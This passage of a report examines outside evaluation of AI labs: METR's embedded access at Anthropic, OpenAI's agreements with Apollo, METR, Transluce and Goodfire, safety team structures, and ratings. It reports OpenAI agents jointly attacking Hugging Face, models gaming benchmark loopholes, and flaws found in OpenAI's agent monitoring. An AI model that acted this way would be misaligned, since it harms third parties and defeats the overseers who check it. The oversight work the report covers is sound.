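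Donors can have ties to the companies too. Open Philanthropy gave ARC about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

The most heated arguments have been over what evaluators can publish. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out some extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR listed these cuts in a forum comment and said none had affected the conclusions. He thought a company's review was reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight.

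For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This probably helped persuade the four competitors to take part.

The terms of a pilot at OpenAI that summer were stricter. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to test how well the company monitored its own agents, and that they found several new weaknesses. Staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information,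 and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers of such a summary cannot tell whether anything was removed or how important it was.

Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small group of people. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the 2025 paper on chain of thought, Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo. Both later joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work at one of these companies has some reason to avoid offending it. But people who have done both jobs know where to look for problems, so a ban on such moves would lose a lot of useful expertise.

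### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to its internal systems or staff. In his essay on pacing the frontier, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

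Negotiations were difficult at first. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

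The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

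Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because Anthropic chose to invite METR and a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

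The exclusion of model architecture could matter a lot. Designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, like those disputed at OpenAI before the October dismissals, are architectural choices. METR would presumably notice if a finished model stopped writing down its reasoning, but it might not be able to warn anyone while Anthropic was still deciding on the design.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is alone in the highest of the company's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and don't need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review.

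Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients, so it will need to explain how Faculty meets those conditions.

The first test of the publication terms came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

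Anthropic's reason is believable, since a competitor could use the best evidence on how AI speeds up research to speed up its own. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe most of what was missing, a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI. Still, people outside Anthropic have to take METR's word for its most important conclusions.

A few weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) had worried about this kind of reliance on private judgement. She thinks outside groups could do valuable work, but that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment test has only learned to pass such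 tests. If two experts can disagree about the same evidence, publishing it matters more than it does in accounting.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a venture-funded interpretability company, and Anthropic was an early investor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

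OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. thezvi points out that it did not mention Altman's promise.

The table sets the four agreements beside Anthropic's with METR. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
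| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unknown |
| Staff | Six | Six | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for risk assessment staff | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | The inner workings of models during training |
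| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Approved staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Unknown | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | No veto. Narrow redactions, which METR can criticise | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Findings as the work proceeds |
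| Main audience | The public | The public | The public | OpenAI, and the public for released models | OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed plan. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This partly answers Cotra, because each claim is specific enough for Apollo to find a counterexample, though Apollo can't prove any of them in four months. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that no start date was known when the agreement became public, and that OpenAI can limit access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

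METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and also wanted to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less than METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

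Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good. This is useful because managers who rely on a bad test may release a dangerous model believing it is safe. Goodfire's work looks more like contract research than an outside check, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. "Imagine being an 'employee'" under those conditions, she said (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

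The limits on conversation may do more harm than the missing Slack access. Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the claim properly, which would reveal who the engineer was. Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

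A company has a fair reason to want rumours checked before an assessor publishes them. But according to the researchers, two of the October dismissals were over contact with outside safety organisations, and an employee who remembers the dismissals may prefer to say nothing. The private interviews METR had asked for would have avoided part of this problem.

The dismissed researchers had seen some of the negotiations. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point that the access is not employee-like,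 since an employee normally has Slack and can talk to other employees.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners, because no law forced OpenAI to sign them.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can follow a process to get a company statement on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said on X that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

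OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, but it had plenty of advice. It had published its own guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. In September, GovAI, the group that had left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. By those recommendations, six weeks or four months is a trial. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a competitor with similar secrets could offer broader access.

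Apollo Research had itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It signed with OpenAI about six weeks later. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, or that it could negotiate more after a successful pilot. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 is supposed to include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model, and should give some indication of whether OpenAI means to deepen access.

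### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement with METR in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator, though this ratio overstates the problem because most of them don't work on anything METR needs to examine. Krell's advice to treat the arrangement as a pilot still seems sensible.

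METR can't easily send more people. Six people are already about a sixth of its staff, and it also has to assess OpenAI and review Risk Reports. METR used to think companies' reluctance to share information limited its work more than its own capacity did. In 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR had plenty of money but was struggling to find enough researchers.

Many people who could do this work are employed by the companies, so METR will probably have to keep recruiting from them. Some recruits will arrive with vested shares. Anthropic's rule bars evaluators from holding equity, so a former employee would have to either sell those shares before assessing the company or work on a competitor's models. Selling is easier now that the shares trade on the Nasdaq.

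## Comparing the companies: team structure, staffing, research output and ratings

METR's researchers report to their own nonprofit even while they work at Anthropic. A company's own safety staff report to someone inside it, and developers disagree about who that should be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader, while Google began moving a testing team out of its AI lab. Each company said its change would give safety staff more influence.

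### A separate team or an integrated one

The argument for integration is mostly about timing, because many safety measures have to go into a model while engineers are building it. If a training task rewards cheating, for example, someone has to notice before the run starts, and safety staff will hear about the run in time only if they work with the people planning it. Mark Chen gave a similar reason for OpenAI's merger, and the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed complained that product teams consulted them too late.

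The argument for separating safety staff from product teams is that it makes it easier for them to object to a launch. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch should wait two months. If the delay would make the manager who sets her pay miss a target, she has a strong reason to ask for two weeks instead, or to call the problem minor. In a separate team, her manager's targets don't depend on the launch date. A separate team can also review all of a company's products together and report its findings to senior management without a product manager summarising them first.

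Part of the disagreement comes from treating two jobs as one. People who build safeguards need to work closely with the model's developers, while those who judge whether the safeguards are good enough need some independence, because they are assessing their colleagues' work. A company can have both groups, but OpenAI's merger put them under the same person.

No major developer is known to publish a log of what its safety staff recommended and when, what managers decided, and whether the problems staff warned about occurred later. If a company published such a log from before and after it moved its safety team, anyone could check whether advice came earlier and whether managers followed more of it. Companies often reorganise just as they speed up their releases, so separating the effects of the two changes would require logs from several companies.

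The known cases suggest that a team's authority and resources matter more than its place in the company's structure. OpenAI's Superalignment team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team were both separate, and by insiders' accounts neither got what it asked for. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach knew about the problem early, as integration is supposed to allow, but had no power to stop the tests.

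### What the Columbia accident adds

A well-known case for separation comes from spaceflight. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended changes to NASA's organisation as well as to the shuttle.

After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but instead found overconfident managers and engineers and the remains of a once-strong safety programme. The journalist Graham Warwick notes that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s.

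The board's main organisational recommendation was to have an independent Technical Engineering Authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, which let a shuttle fly even though part of it doesn't meet a requirement. According to NASA, the board said this authority should have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Managers would still run the shuttle programme, but they could no longer waive a requirement to launch on time.

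The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not want to isolate safety from engineering. It also told NASA to reorganise the office that integrates the parts of the shuttle, and it called for a culture that learns in the executive summary carried by Spaceflight Now. The board wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress with these changes.

At an AI company, the closest equivalent to a waiver is a decision to release a model even though the people who tested it aren't satisfied. Managers make that decision at OpenAI, and two of the founders make it at Anthropic, so neither arrangement would meet the board's condition.

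The comparison is limited because NASA had written requirements for the shuttle, and an independent engineer could check a part against them. Ajeya Cotra pointed out, when discussing auditing, that AI has no settled rules like these. An independent authority at an AI company would therefore have to rely much more on its own judgement, which managers could dispute more easily.

NASA is also a government agency that depends on Congress for its budget, and it faced no competitor about to launch a better shuttle. An AI company would set up such an authority voluntarily and could abolish it when it became burdensome. An authority that ruled only on releases would also have had no power over the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

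The board was explaining one accident, with Challenger as an obvious precedent, and did not compare programmes with and without an independent authority. Its recommendation is worth a lot as the judgement of people who had studied one organisation very closely, but the board did not estimate how much independence improves safety.

### How many people work on safety

Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees across the four companies, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

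*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a very different figure for OpenAI, estimating that 15 people there worked full-time on technical AI safety. It estimates 30 at Google DeepMind and 620 in the whole field. These estimates are based partly on companies' published research agendas and output, so they can miss people who publish little.

OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown thirteenfold in a few months, so most of the gap between the two estimates must come from different definitions of safety staff. Its Safety Systems group alone had more than 80 people in late 2024. The lower estimate of 15 presumably excludes most of them because they work on current products, and it is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate for AGI safety staff alone.

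Safety staff as a percentage of all employees is even harder to interpret. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires another 2,000 people to sell and support its products, the share falls from 5% to 2.5% even though the safety team hasn't changed. The safety team's share of research staff or computing power would be more informative.

The companies could settle much of this by publishing staff numbers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff each of their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects but no headcounts.

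### What the companies publish

A company's research papers are easier to count than its safety staff. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, and found 80. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, then sorted the papers by topic, mostly based on their titles and abstracts.

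Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. Only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. The search found no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting or on controlling a model that might be misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues partly attribute this pattern to commercial incentives. Research on human feedback makes a product more useful and spares its maker embarrassment, but they saw little commercial reason for companies to study model organisms or multi-agent safety. They were too pessimistic about model organisms, which Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers now covers. The gap in multi-agent safety looks more serious now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to attack Hugging Face. The study's main weakness is that it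 could not include unpublished work, and companies have commercial and security reasons to keep some safety research private.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. For most comparisons they divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

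The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and work on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. A keyword search found that just 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use.

The study used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, which will have led to some mistakes, and it undercounts Meta because it did not collect papers from Meta's website. Still, the result is awkward for those who support placing safety staff with product teams. Those staff may learn more about how products affect people, but little of it seems to reach the public. Strauss and colleagues suggest one reason is that companies have an economic incentive not to publicise findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation.

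The AI Safety Index has the newest count of papers that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm. It extends a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracker AI Lab Watch.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
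| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Stein-Perlman chose the papers up to July 2025 and the institute chose the later ones, so the standard may have shifted. Minor papers also count as much as major ones. OpenAI's total fell from 12 to 9 in the year after it closed the Superalignment team, but Google DeepMind's fell from 11 to 9 without a comparable closure. These numbers are too small to show how closing the team affected OpenAI's research.

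### Reading a list of departures

News reports often list the safety researchers who have left a company. To tell whether a list is unusually long, a reader has to know how many departures to expect:

expected departures = size of the team × normal yearly rate of leaving

The same number of departures could suggest loyalty or collapse, depending on the size of the team. Suppose ten safety staff leave OpenAI in a year, and 15% of staff at similar companies leave in an ordinary year. (Both figures are invented.) If OpenAI has 200 safety staff, as in Olson's count, about 30 would normally leave, so ten is remarkably few. If it has 15, as in the 2025 estimate, about two would normally leave, and ten would be two thirds of the team.

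Kokotajlo estimated that the group shrank from about 30 people to about 16 in 2024. His estimate is more useful than most lists of departures because it includes the size of the group. At a normal rate of 15% a year, four or five of the 30 would have left, and even at 25%, only seven or eight would have. If his estimate is roughly right, a net loss of about 14 is good evidence that something unusual happened.

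Seniority also matters. Jan Leike's resignation probably hurt OpenAI more than losing several junior researchers would have. But journalists mostly report the moves of well-known people, so their coverage is a poor guide to how staff in general move between employers. The companies don't publish their safety teams' turnover rates, which would show whether the well-known cases are typical.

### The AI Safety Index

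The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known ratings of AI developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then graded the companies in the domains they knew well. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked.

The institute turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0) and averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domains. These are the grades from the scorecard on Future of Life Institute's site and its Future of Life Institute two-page summary:

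| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
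| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The text of the full report gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the scorecard rounds every company down, so C is the grade consistent with how the other companies were graded.

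These grades are mostly based on what companies disclose, promise and set up. Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of benchmark tests of model behavior. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute says it has to take official company reports as truthful and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

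OpenAI's example shows that good disclosure doesn't guarantee safety. The index ranked it first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The first warning signs of the Hugging Face attack had appeared inside OpenAI by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the reviewers had no way of knowing about them. However, OpenAI's survey answers did contain a relevant warning. The company said outside safety tests of its model had finished only after many of its own teams were already using it.

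Tests of the models themselves can produce a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs 17 benchmarks on how models behave as agents. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, a difference that a single grade for Google DeepMind would hide.

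Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the test that OpenAI's model won.

The index is more useful for tracking what companies have promised. For instance, it shows that Google DeepMind's framework has become weaker in one respect while covering more risks. In the first version, the company wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if safeguards weren't ready. In the second, it said a response might involve a pause, and the third has no such commitment. For its most dangerous level, Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations.

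Like the Columbia board, the reviewers also worried about who makes the final decision. The institute recommends that OpenAI stop allowing its leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

### The teams compared

None of the teams in this table is known to have had a formal veto over releases.

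| Team | Dates | Leader or reporting line | Power over releases | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's AGI safety team | Since 2016 | Within the lab, in a safety organisation under Anca Dragan by 2024 | Advice and tests, with internal councils approving responses | Continues |
| Google's AI Responsibility team | Until 2026 in Google DeepMind | Helen King, moving to Global Affairs | Tests Gemini | Transferred with a promise to keep its staff |
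| Google's Ethical AI team | Since 2017 | Google's research division, under Marian Croak from 2021 | Persuasion | Lost both leaders within three months |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Until March 2023 | A corporate vice president | Advice | Most staff dispersed, the last seven laid off |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | 2018 to September 2022 | Margaret Stewart, a vice president | Advice | Closed |
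| Meta's Responsible AI team | Until November 2023 | Unclear | Advice | Most staff moved to a product division |
| OpenAI's first safety team | 2016 to early 2021 | Research, whose vice president was Dario Amodei | Influence through Amodei | Several members founded Anthropic, and OpenAI rebuilt the work |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | None known | Closed, staff moved or left |
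| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Advice | Closed, staff moved |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | None known | Closed, staff moved |
| OpenAI's Safety Systems group | Since 2023 | Mia Glaese, head of research and safety, since July 2026 | Builds and tests safeguards | Continues |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Since October 2023 | Risk leads under Saachi Jain since mid-2026 | Tests go to an advisory group, and managers decide | Work continues, existence as a team disputed |
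| Anthropic's alignment science team | Current | Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger | Evidence and advice | Continues |
| Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Current | Policy organisation, then the Anthropic Institute from March 2026 | Tests inform the scaling officer and chief executive | Continues |
| xAI's safety team | Two or three people for most of 2025 | Jimmy Ba, who also led research | None known | Senior staff left, xAI later recruited more |
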